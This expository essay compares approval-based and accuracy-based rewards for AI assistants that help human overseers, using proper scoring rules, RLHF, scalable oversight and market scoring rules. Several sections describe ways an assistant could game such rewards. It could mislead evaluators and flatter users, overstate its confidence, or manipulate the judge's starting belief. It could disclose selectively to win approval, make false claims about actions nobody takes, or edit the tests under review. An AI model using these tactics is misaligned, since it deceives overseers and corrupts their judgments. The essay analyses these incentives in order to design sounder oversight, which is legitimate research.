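# Scoring an AI assistant by how much it improves its human overseers' judgments

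## Rewarding approval and rewarding accuracy

People who oversee AI systems increasingly use other AI systems as assistants, which supply evidence, arguments or criticism to help them decide whether a piece of work is right. Developers train such an assistant with a numerical reward. The reward could measure how much the person liked the help or how much closer to the truth it brought the person's belief. Work on the second kind of reward draws on the statistics of forecasting and the economics of paying for information.

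In this example, a reviewer (the judge) has ten minutes to decide whether a program solves a coding problem. The set-up comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), in which students had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The program here is incorrect because it handles short inputs but fails on long ones. Before getting any help, the judge puts the chance that it is correct at 60%.

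One assistant writes a fluent walk-through of the code and shows two simple tests passing. The judge becomes 90% confident that the program is correct and gives the answer five stars. A second assistant sends a single line naming a long input on which the program fails. The judge tries the input and drops to 10%, but gives three stars because the line was curt and took some work to check. A reward based on stars is therefore higher for the first assistant.

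Rewarding accuracy means scoring the judge's belief instead. If "correct" counts as 1 and "wrong" as 0, the error is the squared distance between the belief and the truth. The judge started with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The walk-through raised it to 0.81, so the first assistant earns −0.45. The single line cut it to 0.01, so the second earns +0.35. The star ratings are invented, and many reviewers would be grateful to learn about the bug. But a reviewer who gives five stars believes at that moment that the program works, and the rating can't correct for that mistaken belief.

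### How ratings become a reward

An approval reward depends on how highly the judge rates what the assistant said. The standard way to train on one is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks into three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions by training it on examples of good answers. They then collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a separate reward model, which gives any answer a score predicting how much people would like it. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and the reward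 model learned from comparisons between pairs of them.

Wen and colleagues distinguish three quantities: whether an answer is correct, how a person short of time rates it, and an automatic imitation of that rating, which training pushes upward. If people tend to approve of wrong answers that are assertive or long, the imitation will also tend to score those answers highly. Training can then exploit this tendency, and Wen and colleagues found that it can make evaluators easier to mislead.

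OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar case in a commercial product. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. The case doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding approval, because OpenAI blamed several changes acting together, with the thumbs data likely amplifying the problem. A trial with a small number of users had looked good before launch because they seemed to like the model, but user approval is a poor test for sycophancy, since sycophancy raises approval.

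For some tasks, approval is the right target. Lambert gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. No fact makes one of them correct, and the reader's preference is more or less all there is to learn. The rest of this discussion concerns questions that do have a correct answer, such as whether a program works.

### Work that the overseer cannot easily check

RLHF relies on the fact that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert notes. This helps less as models take on work that their overseers cannot follow. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety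 and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect the difficulty to grow with the gap in capability, and they do not plan to rely on human overseers alone for sufficiently powerful systems. One failure they have in mind is an AI system whose confident answers pass human review even though the system has information showing that they are wrong.

An overseer can also fail because there is too much to read. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left behind about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). METR's small team had AI systems read the material, at a cost of roughly $400,000, but still faced the question of whether those systems had reported it truthfully. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation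 Models for Oversight*, proposes building an "oversight assistant" to answer questions about a model's behaviour, and requires that overseers can justifiably trust its answers.

The talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proposes checking the assistant recursively, on the grounds that evaluating is easier than producing, evaluating the evaluator should be easier still, and help at each level makes the next one manageable. That may work, but only if the help improves judgment at each level. Bridgers (2024), in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on assistants for people who check facts, warned that assistance can improve raters' accuracy on average while making them less accurate than they would be alone on the questions the assistant gets wrong. Rewarding the assistant for sounding helpful does nothing to prevent this.

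Most of this work is still at the research stage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios but no documented case of a frontier lab using scalable oversight protocols in production.

To measure whether an assistant improved someone's judgment, researchers need to know the right answer while that person does not. Bowman and colleagues use a design called sandwiching. They choose tasks on which the model is more capable than the participants but less capable than experts. The participants work with the model but without the experts, who evaluate the result only at the end. In a simpler version, an existing answer key replaces the experts.

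### Grading a probability

The judge states a probabilistic belief b, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the probability that the answer to the question is yes. A verdict of "correct" or "wrong" would not show how sure the judge is, and assistants mostly influence people by changing how sure they are. The resolution is the event or check that later determines the true answer y, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. In the programming task of Wen and colleagues, the resolution is a set of unit tests, 34 per problem on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them.

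A scoring rule S(b, y) turns the belief and the answer into a grade. Two rules dominate in practice. The Brier score, named after a 1950 proposal by Brier, is

S(b, y) = −(b − y)²

and the logarithmic score, which goes back at least to Good in 1952, is

S(b, y) = ln b if y = 1, and ln(1 − b) if y = 0.

For both scores, higher is better and 0 is perfect. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that much of the recent literature flips the sign and treats the score as a penalty. It also notes that the forecasting site Metaculus grades its users with the logarithmic score. Some authors sum the Brier score over both possible answers, which only doubles the score for a yes-or-no question.

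Both rules are strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define this property through expected scores. Suppose a person's real belief is p and they report q. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score, computed with p, than q = p. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score.

For the Brier score a line of algebra is enough to show it. The expected score is −[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which rearranges to

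−p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The first term comes from real uncertainty, and the person cannot change it. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only at q = p. The expected logarithmic score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q). Its slope in q, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is also zero only at q = p.

The table shows the expected scores of a person whose real belief is 70%. The last column shows the linear score, a rule that sounds just as reasonable as the others, in which the score equals the probability that the person gave to the true answer.

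| Reported belief | Brier | Logarithmic | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% (honest) | **−0.21** | **−0.611** | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.30 | −∞ | **0.70** |

Under the linear score, the best policy is to claim certainty. *SanSi* (2026), a paper on training a decision model, describes the same problem in reinforcement learning. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option, so training teaches the model which answer to choose but leaves its stated probability meaningless. Subtracting that probability from the reward fixes this because training then follows the Brier score on average.

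Human evaluators face the same kind of incentive. Wen and colleagues paid their programming reviewers $9 for a correct decision at 100% confidence, $4 for a correct one at 75%, $2 for "unsure", $2 for a wrong decision at 75% and $1 for a wrong one at 100%. A reviewer whose guess is equally likely to be right or wrong would earn an average of $5 by claiming 100% confidence, $3 by claiming 75% and $2 by answering "unsure". The researchers chose these payments to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the confidence figures as true probabilities. The choice is reasonable for an experiment about verdicts, but it would be a bad one for an experiment that scored assistants by how much those figures moved.

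The two proper rules differ most near certainty. The Brier score of a single belief is never below −1, but the logarithmic score has no lower bound, so one mistake made with 100% confidence outweighs any number of good forecasts.

### The accuracy gain

The proposal is to pay the assistant the difference between two such scores:

reward = S(belief after, answer) − S(belief before, answer)

This is the accuracy gain. It scores two of the judge's beliefs against the same true answer. In the opening case, the Brier version gives the walk-through −0.45 and the single line +0.35, while the logarithmic version gives them −1.39 and +0.81.

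Subtracting the earlier score means an assistant earns nothing for staying silent or for agreeing with a judge who was already right and doesn't change their probability. The subtraction does not change the assistant's incentive, because the assistant cannot affect a belief that the judge recorded before getting help. Gneiting and Raftery note that a proper scoring rule stays proper when a term of this kind is added. If the assistant's own probability is 20%, its expected reward is highest when the judge also ends at 20%.

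Dividing the judge's improvement by the improvement that was possible makes hard and easy questions count alike, but it can reward the assistant for pushing the judge past the assistant's own belief. Meteorologists call such ratios skill scores, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper. For example, if the judge starts at 60% on a single question scored with the Brier score, an assistant whose own probability is 70% would do best to push the judge to 84%. This distortion fades when forecasters compute the ratio over many independent questions. Using the plain difference between the judge's scores before and after avoids it even on a single question.

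In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), participants stated a belief about the age of a person in a photograph, saw a recommendation from an "AI Assistant", and could then revise their belief. The experimenters picked one round at random, then picked either the earlier or the later belief from it, and used a proper scoring rule to set the chance of a $6 bonus. Paying for the improvement between the two beliefs would have given participants a reason to understate what they knew at the start. During the experiment, the researchers said only that truthful answers maximised the chance of the bonus, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations of such rules can make people less truthful. Participants could learn more about the rule afterwards.

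Three difficulties stand between this formula and a working method of oversight.

Several contributors may have to share one gain. Suppose one assistant finds the input on which the program fails, and another shows that the problem statement allows inputs of that length. Neither fact alone changes the judge's belief, but together they lower it from 60% to 10%. The formula gives a gain of 0.35 but does not divide it between the assistants. One candidate for dividing it is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over all possible orders of arrival. There are also reasons to want more than one assistant. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, study experts who choose which possible outcomes a decision maker should consider. They prove that no scoring rule can reliably lead a single expert to supply the simplest set that the decision needs. Such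 a rule would have to give the simplest set the top score whenever it suffices, so the expert could also submit it when it does not. Scoring two experts jointly can give them the right incentive, and the researchers apply this idea to language models that pick a few unit tests to help a weaker judge compare two pieces of code.

Many questions have no checkable answer. We can run a test suite to find out whether a program works, at least for practical purposes, but we have no comparable check for whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair. The formula cannot produce a number without the answer, y. Peer prediction tries to avoid needing a checkable answer by scoring a report on how well it predicts other reports.

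Participants may also game the score. An assistant that can influence the judge before the judge's belief is first measured can raise its score by making that belief less accurate. Contributors who share a reward may find ways to raise it together without telling the judge anything useful, and people with a stake in the judge's final decision may accept a poor score in order to sway it.

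## The theory of one assistant and one judge

Let p₀ be the judge's belief before hearing from the assistant and p₁ the belief afterwards. Let q be the probability of a "yes" given all the evidence, the assistant's as well as the judge's. Under the logarithmic score, the accuracy gain is ln(p₁/p₀) if the answer turns out to be yes and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it turns out to be no. The expected gain is

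q ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)),

which equals the difference between two distances:

expected gain = KL(q‖p₀) − KL(q‖p₁).

Here KL(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a belief p is from a probability q, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. So the assistant's score is the distance between the judge's belief and the probability the evidence supports at the start, minus that distance at the end. The Brier score has the same structure with squared distances, (q − p₀)² − (q − p₁)².

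If the code reviewer starts at 60% and all the evidence together supports 20%, an assistant that brings the reviewer down to 30% earns 0.309 on average. Reaching 20% earns the maximum, 0.335. Going past that to 5% earns only 0.195, and at 1% the assistant loses 0.094, because the logarithmic score imposes a large penalty for near-certainty in the one case in five where the program works.

### What a message is worth on average

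A Bayesian judge knows how reliable the assistant's messages are and updates exactly as probability theory prescribes. For such a judge, the average of KL(q‖p₀) over all the possible evidence is the information about the answer that the judge lacked at the start, and the average of KL(q‖p₁) is the part of it that the message left out. The difference is the mutual information between the message and the answer, given what the judge already knew. It equals the average fall in the judge's uncertainty, measured for a belief p by its entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2022) proves the same result for people who reveal information in a prediction market.

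For example, suppose an assistant searches for inputs that make a program fail. It finds one for 75% of incorrect programs and never reports a false one. The judge again starts at 60%.

| What happens | Chance | Belief after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program wrong, failing input found | 30% | 0% | +0.916 |
| Program correct, nothing found | 60% | 85.7% | +0.357 |
| Program wrong, nothing found | 10% | 85.7% | −1.030 |

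The average gain is 0.386. The entropy calculation gives the same number, since the judge's uncertainty falls from 0.673 to an average of 0.287. In one case out of ten, the assistant loses more than one point even though it searched properly and reported honestly, so a single score is weak evidence of how good an assistant is.

Mutual information is never negative, so an assistant's messages cannot make a Bayesian judge's judgments worse on average. If the assistant's average gain stays below zero over many questions, the judge must be misreading the messages.

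### Steering the judge

The assistant cannot change q, and for now suppose that it cannot change p₀ either. It then maximises its reward by making KL(q‖p₁) as small as possible, using its own best estimate in place of q. If it can steer the judge freely, it will bring the judge to exactly its own belief. This is a much better outcome than the one an approval reward favours, but the reward does not depend on how the assistant persuades the judge, so a sound argument and an invented statistic earn the same reward if they lead the judge to the same probability.

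A trader in a prediction market has a similar incentive. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) explains that, under the logarithmic rule, a risk-neutral trader who thinks only about the current round moves the market price to their own belief. But the trader sets the price directly, while the assistant can influence the judgment only through the judge's reasoning and gains from exploiting any quirk in it. *The Value of AI Advice* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that an adviser trying to add value has to be persuasive as well as accurate, because people accept or reject advice partly based on its stated confidence.

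Suppose a judge starts at 50% and moves only halfway to the probability the assistant states. If the assistant believes 70% and says so, the judge moves to 60%, for an expected accuracy gain of 0.061. If the assistant says 90% instead, the judge moves to 70% and the expected gain rises to 0.082. Training on the accuracy gain would therefore teach this assistant to say 90% when it believes 70%.

Real people under-react to advice in some settings, and exaggerating the advice's confidence can help them. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) asked people to identify the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment or a person's income bracket. Participants answered, saw advice and could then revise their answers. The advice was right about 80% of the time, but people changed their responses only about half the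 time. The researchers modelled this behaviour to work out how far to inflate the advice's displayed confidence. Among new participants in Britain, inflated advice raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over unaltered advice on the paintings and by 1.7 points on the cities. The advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, so any change that made them follow it more would tend to improve their answers.

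The argument for overstatement is that the judge in the halfway example ends up believing what the evidence supports, whereas the honest figure would not have moved them far enough. Vodrahalli and colleagues nonetheless agree that their method can mislead users, and do not propose it for practical use. Overstatement also creates problems for oversight.

With the halfway judge, an assistant that believes 75% has to say 100%. It will also say 100% for every belief above that, so the judge can no longer tell a fair bet from a near-certainty. A reader who takes the 90% at face value ends at 90%, and the assistant's message then lowers the score by 0.071 on average. Once judges notice the exaggeration, they will discount it further, and the assistant will have to exaggerate more. By the same logic, an assistant does better by understating its confidence to a judge who over-reacts, and experiments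 on human judges have measured over-reliance too. A safer remedy is to keep the stated figure honest, perhaps by scoring it separately with a proper rule, and to tell judges that they tend to under-react.

### The starting belief and the choice of questions

If the judge's starting belief is recorded before the assistant has any contact with the judge, subtracting that belief's score does not change the assistant's incentives. *Strategy-Proof Incentives for Predictions* (2018) describes markets where each payment subtracts the previous trader's score, which also leaves incentives unchanged.

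An assistant that can speak before the judge's starting belief is recorded has an incentive to first move the judge away from what the assistant believes. Suppose the assistant's probability is 90% and the judge's is 60%. Moving the judge straight to 90% scores 0.226. If the assistant first talks the judge down to 20%, and that is recorded as the starting belief, then moving the judge to 90% scores 1.146. That is about five times as much, although the judge ends with the same belief in both cases.

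Scoring both moves removes the gain, because the assistant loses 0.919 on average by talking the judge down and later wins back exactly that amount. This protection weakens when other contributors speak between the two moves. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) notes that honesty guarantees may fail for a trader who can act both before and after honest traders. According to *The Structure of Signals* (2012), a trader can gain from such bluffs when two pieces of evidence are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

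The problem can also build up over a series of questions. An assistant that teaches the reviewer to try long inputs makes the reviewer's starting beliefs about later programs more accurate, which shrinks its own future rewards. It would keep those rewards if it named the failing input each time without explaining anything. Developers could avoid this by taking the starting belief from comparable people who have never used the assistant, but this would give a noisier estimate of what each reviewer believed.

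The choice of questions can distort the score too. Suppose that help is worth 0.8 on each of two questions and 0.1 on each of eight others. An assistant that helps with all ten gains 2.4 in total, an average of 0.24 per question. One that helps only with the first two gains 1.6 in total, but averages 0.8 per question helped. If developers reward the average over questions on which the assistant spoke, it can more than triple its reward by staying silent on the other eight. Counting silence as zero and adding up the gains over all the questions fixes this. That fix does not help if the assistant can influence which questions the judge looks at, because the assistant can then raise the sum by steering the judge towards the questions on which the judge is most mistaken, and these may not be the ones that matter most.

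### Ideal and real gains

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what a message could do for a judge from what it does. Their result covers both the Brier and the logarithmic score:

realised gain = marginal value of the message − misuse penalty.

The marginal value is what an ideal user would gain from the message on top of the judge's own information. The penalty is the average distance between the belief an ideal user would form and the belief the judge forms. For a Bayesian judge the penalty is zero, and under the logarithmic score the marginal value is then the mutual information from before.

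An assistant's marginal value depends heavily on the information the judge already has. Amin and colleagues imagine a disease that affects one person in a thousand, with a doctor and an AI system that each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Two flags based on independent evidence raise it to 83.1%, so the two sources are worth a lot together even though neither is worth much alone. But an accurate system that only summarises an X-ray the expert has already read adds almost nothing.

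The theory's main case of misuse is correlation neglect, in which the judge treats the assistant's evidence as independent of their own although the two overlap. In the model, the judge and the assistant each estimate an unknown quantity by averaging some clues from a common pool. The overlap λ is the share of the assistant's clues that the judge already has, and the judge counts those clues twice. Assistance still always helps if λ is below one half. If λ is above one half, a weak assistant makes the judge less accurate, and only a sufficiently strong one makes up for the double counting.

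The strength of evidence can be measured by its precision (one divided by its variance). If the judge's prior knowledge and the judge's own clues each have a precision of 1, a judge working alone has an expected squared error of 0.500. With an assistant that has a precision of 0.4 and an overlap of 70%, an ideal user would cut the error to 0.489, but a judge who neglects the correlation would raise it to 0.514. With the same overlap, the assistant would need a precision above 0.8 to help such a judge.

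Rewarding the assistant for the realised gain penalises it for this misuse, and so encourages it to leave out what the judge already knows. Amin and colleagues similarly recommend training systems to predict what people miss. Their model also implies that if people never learn to use assistance better, a strong enough system will eventually do better alone than a person using it.

Developers can estimate the ideal part from past decisions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define the agent-complementary information value of a signal V, given decisions D that people have already made, as

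R(D and V) − R(D),

where R is the expected payoff of an ideal user who sees the items in brackets. The reasoning is that any information people used should show up in their decisions. To estimate the value, the researchers train one model to predict the truth from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus the signal, then compare the payoffs. A low value means either that the signal is uninformative or that people have already exploited it.

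In a test of the measure, 421 people guessed house prices in Ames, Iowa, before and after seeing an AI prediction. The two AI models tested were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had disguised so that participants could not interpret them. Measured in percentage error, that model offered an ideal user more than twice as much additional value as the other. Participants' own errors fell by 6.24 percentage points with it and 5.96 with the other, a much smaller difference. The difference grew to 6.94 against 5.31 when the display also highlighted the features that let the model add to human guesses. So the measure ranked the two models correctly, but people needed to see which features carried the new information before they gained much from it.

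The gap between ideal and real use was also large in a deepfake detection task that Guo and colleagues reanalysed. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of the available information value and unaided human judgments about 15%, but the judgments people made after seeing the predictions carried only about 30%. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2024), an earlier analysis of the same task, found that unaided people made especially poor use of flickering faces, a clue the AI used well. People used this clue better after seeing the AI's predictions, but still not as well as the AI did.

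### An assistant with a stake in the verdict

An assistant may also have a stake in the verdict. For example, a model that helps review its own program might gain from approval whether or not the program works. Economists study such situations as Bayesian persuasion, and *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) applies this theory to AI. A sender publicly commits to a rule for choosing messages. The receiver knows the rule, updates correctly on the message and takes the action that looks best. The receiver's belief, averaged over the possible messages, must equal the starting belief, but the sender can choose how much it varies from message to message.

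Suppose 30% of programs are correct, and the judge approves any program that is at least 50% likely to be correct. If the assistant designs a test suite that catches every error, the judge approves only the 30% that are correct. If it instead designs a suite that passes every correct program and three in seven incorrect ones, a program that passes is exactly 50% likely to be correct. The judge therefore approves every program that passes, which is 60% of all programs, and half of those are incorrect. This happens even though the judge knows how weak the suite is and reasons correctly, and the assistant never lies.

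In general, the sender's payoff can be plotted as a curve over the receiver's possible beliefs. The best payoff the sender can achieve is the height, at the starting belief, of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the payoff curve. This is why partial disclosure is often best for the sender.

The weak suite still produces a positive accuracy gain, averaging 0.195 under the logarithmic score, compared with 0.611 for the complete suite. So a positive gain doesn't prove that an assistant is disinterested. Rewarding accuracy helps if the reward is large enough. In this example, an assistant rewarded with the accuracy gain plus a bonus for each approval chooses the complete suite if the bonus is below 2 ln 2, or about 1.39 points. Above that, it chooses the weak suite again.

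Cheng and You had language models argue for contested claims to another language model, the receiver, which chose one of seven stances from strong opposition to strong support. DeepSeek-R1 moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 steps in the static setting and 1.27 in the dynamic one, compared with 0.04 and 0.42 for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Reinforcement learning made small models considerably more persuasive. These results show that training can improve this skill, but they don't measure influence over people because the receivers were models. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists as an open problem whether limiting the form of messages could make a manipulative AI reveal more.

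### Judgments that change the outcome

So far we have assumed that the answer is fixed before anyone speaks. But some judgments influence their own answer, and researchers call such predictions performative. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so prevents the rise. If policy makers act whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and acting always prevents the rise, no forecast can be correct.

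*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a more troubling case. An intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of exactly 70% has the best expected score, because it is as close to 90% as a prediction can get without triggering the extra care. An accuracy reward would therefore favour a prediction that results in most of these patients dying.

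Choosing a different proper rule does not solve the problem. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that for every strictly proper rule, there are situations in which the best-scoring report does not match the belief it produces, even when exactly one self-consistent report exists. Predictors who control the outcome directly have an even simpler strategy. In the model of *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014), a trader whose vote helps decide the result can push the price to an extreme and then vote to match it. An assistant that could edit the program under review, or its tests, could use a similar strategy.

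One response is to ask for a separate prediction for each action the decision maker might take. In the Covid example, the assistant could then correctly answer "many cases without distancing, few with it". But only the chosen action's outcome is observed, which lets the assistant manipulate the choice. Suppose a reviewer will merge whichever of two patches looks more likely to work, and the true chances are 50% for patch A and 25% for patch B. Honest predictions lead the reviewer to merge A, for an expected Brier score of −0.25. If the assistant claims that A has only a 20% chance, the reviewer merges B and the expected score improves to −0.19. The false claim about A is never tested because the reviewer does not merge A. Boeken and colleagues, who adapt this example from earlier work, prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

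Rewarding the assistant for the accuracy gain changes its bad incentive but doesn't remove it. If the reviewer started at 50% for both patches, an honest assistant scores zero when the reviewer merges A, because there was no error to correct, and 0.0625 when the reviewer merges B. The assistant now has an incentive to favor the action about which the judge was most mistaken, which here is again the worse patch.

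Boeken and colleagues discuss several repairs. A decision maker can reward the predictor according to how well the decision turns out, but must then specify what counts as a good outcome. The decision maker can also restore the incentive to predict honestly by choosing actions partly at random and giving more weight to the results of rarely chosen ones. Hudson objects that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action even occasionally. When cases repeat, the decision maker can instead score the predictor by estimating how far its predictions lie from the observed frequencies, so that easily predicted actions no longer get a higher score.

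Hudson's own repair is to score competing predictors jointly. Each receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals, so the total is always zero. A predictor gains nothing by steering the decision towards an easy case, because its rivals' scores rise by the same amount. The decision maker acts on the most favourable prediction. If one predictor claims 20% for patch A and its rival honestly says 50%, the reviewer merges A, and the first predictor loses by an average of 0.09. Hudson proves that with at least two predictors, every equilibrium leads to the best action. He also proves that the only symmetric rules that can achieve this are zero-sum rules of this kind.

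The proof assumes that all predictors know the true probabilities, and it establishes only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. Hudson's experiments used a toy environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Models trained on the joint score were more accurate across all actions and gave the decision maker better results than models trained in the ordinary way. Joint scoring also reduced manipulation that models had already learned. However, it requires each predictor to state its own probabilities. Two assistants that advise the same judge leave only one belief to score, the judge's, so developers would have to give each assistant a separate judge or score the assistants' own predictions.

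## The theory of paying contributors in sequence

Several contributors can share one judge if they speak in turn and the developers record the judge's belief after each turn. Each contributor is then scored on how much their turn improved the accuracy of that belief. The economist Robin Hanson proposed this method, called the market scoring rule, in 2003. He designed it for prediction markets, in which traders set the shared probability themselves.

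### The logarithmic market scoring rule

Under the logarithmic version, a contributor who moves the probability of the true answer from p to p′ earns β ln(p′/p), which is β times the logarithmic accuracy gain. The sponsor funds the scheme and chooses β, which converts the score into money.

For example, the code reviewer starts out giving a program a 60% chance of being correct and a 40% chance of being wrong. The program is actually wrong, β is $100, and three contributors speak in turn.

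| Contributor | Message | Belief that the program is wrong | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | The code never checks the input's length | 40% → 60% | +$40.55 |
| Ben | Two simple tests pass | 60% → 30% | −$69.31 |
| Cat | Here is a long input on which it fails | 30% → 90% | +$109.86 |

The payments add up to $81.09, the same amount one contributor would have earned for moving the reviewer straight from 40% to 90%. The score for each belief in between is added to one person's payment and subtracted from the next person's, so it cancels. *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010) describes this as each trader paying the previous trader's score, which leaves the sponsor to pay only for the last one. Cat earns more than the total because she also corrects the reviewer's belief after Ben moved it the wrong way, and Ben's loss covers the difference. Ben may still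 have been honest, since passing tests are real evidence.

The sponsor's loss is capped, however many people take part. The sponsor loses the most when the final belief in the true answer is 100%, which here would cost $91.63. If the market starts with equal probabilities on n possible answers, the maximum loss is β ln n, or $69.31 for a yes-or-no question.

The same scheme can run as a market in shares, as Hossain, Andrade and colleagues explain in *Evidence Markets* (2026). A share in an answer pays $1 if that answer is true and nothing otherwise. If people have bought s₁ shares in "correct" and s₂ in "wrong", the total they have paid so far follows from a cost function,

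C(s₁, s₂) = β ln(exp(s₁/β) + exp(s₂/β)),

and a buyer pays the amount by which a purchase raises C. The price of the next share is the slope of C. For "wrong" that is exp(s₂/β) divided by the sum of the two exponentials, so the two prices always add up to $1 and serve as probabilities. Ann's message corresponds to buying 81.09 shares in "wrong" while their price climbs from 40 to 60 cents. She pays $40.55 and later collects $81.09, for the same profit as in the table. If the program had been correct, she would have lost her $40.55, again just as under the scoring rule. The practical advantage of shares is that traders pay in advance, so the sponsor never has to collect a debt from someone who made the forecast worse.

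### Paying for arguments

A price shows what traders believe but not why. Four proposals apply similar ideas to arguments, and they differ in whether payment depends on the truth or on someone's later opinion.

Hanson himself proposes a contest in informative discussion. One speaker at a time holds the stage while the audience trades in a market on a question that will eventually have a checkable answer. The organisers decide in advance how to rate the informativeness of each possible set of prices, rating confident prices higher, and credit each speaker with the information added while they spoke. They could give debaters equal time and compare the totals, or auction the stage in short periods and pay each winner in proportion to the information added, so that the people who expect to add the most bid the most.

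Traders here lose money if they believe a bad argument, but the speaker's payment doesn't directly depend on the truth. A speaker who moves the price from 50% to 90% collects the same amount whether the answer turns out to be yes or no. A market scoring rule would fix this by paying only for movements in the right direction.

Paul Christiano's *Of arguments and wagers* (2014) removes the need for a checkable answer. Alice and Bob disagree, and both care about the opinion of Judy, who has too little time to hear their arguments. She asks them to bet on which of them would convince her. If one declines, she can treat the matter as settled. If both would stake $200 against her $100, she can accept both bets, hear the argument and end up $100 ahead whoever wins, which pays for her time without favouring either side. Otherwise she can usually infer the probability from the odds and skip the argument.

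The bets can also cover parts of an argument. In Christiano's example, two experts argue about the number of trees in North America. A false total must rest on a false figure for some country, then for some region, and eventually for a single hill where Judy could settle the dispute. A liar should therefore expect to lose at some level, so the threat of checking is mostly what deters lying. To limit the demands on Judy, Christiano replaces dollars with points that stand for minutes of her attention. When there are N comparable claims, he suggests staking no more than about 1/√N of the total on each, so that luck does not decide the outcome.

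Christiano writes that Alice and Bob are "betting about what Judy will believe, not about the facts ...". A commenter objected that the two experts could cooperate to mislead Judy on anything more complicated than a yes-or-no question. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one expert argues for the truth, and that it relies on some experts wanting to do so.

The research organisation Ought faced a related problem in its work on dialog markets, where many people contribute to a shared piece of work and the sponsor must divide the reward. Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards* describes someone who offers $100 for improvements to a Wikipedia page and receives about 500 edits. Judging each edit could cost more than the edit is worth. The basic solution is to evaluate each edit with a small probability ε and, if it is evaluated and found to be worth r, pay r/ε. With ε at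 2%, an edit worth 50 cents earns $25 one time in fifty and nothing otherwise, so payments are right on average but vary widely.

To smooth the payments, Ought would train a model on the evaluated edits to predict the value of the others, using signs such as the author's record and other users' votes. People would then produce whatever the model scores highly. If long comments tend to get high ratings, rewarding length would bring in long, poor comments. Even without that problem, the payments would depend on the sponsor's considered judgment of what helped, which may differ from what was true.

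Evan Hubinger's market making, which researchers have since tried with language models, uses two models and a judge. One model, the predictor, predicts what the judge will finally believe. The other, the adversary, supplies an argument, the predictor revises its prediction, and the process repeats. Training rewards the predictor for matching the judge's final belief and the adversary for shifting the prediction. Once the predictor has anticipated every argument that could move the judge, the adversary can no longer shift the prediction. In principle, the predictor then immediately states what the judge would believe after hearing all the arguments.

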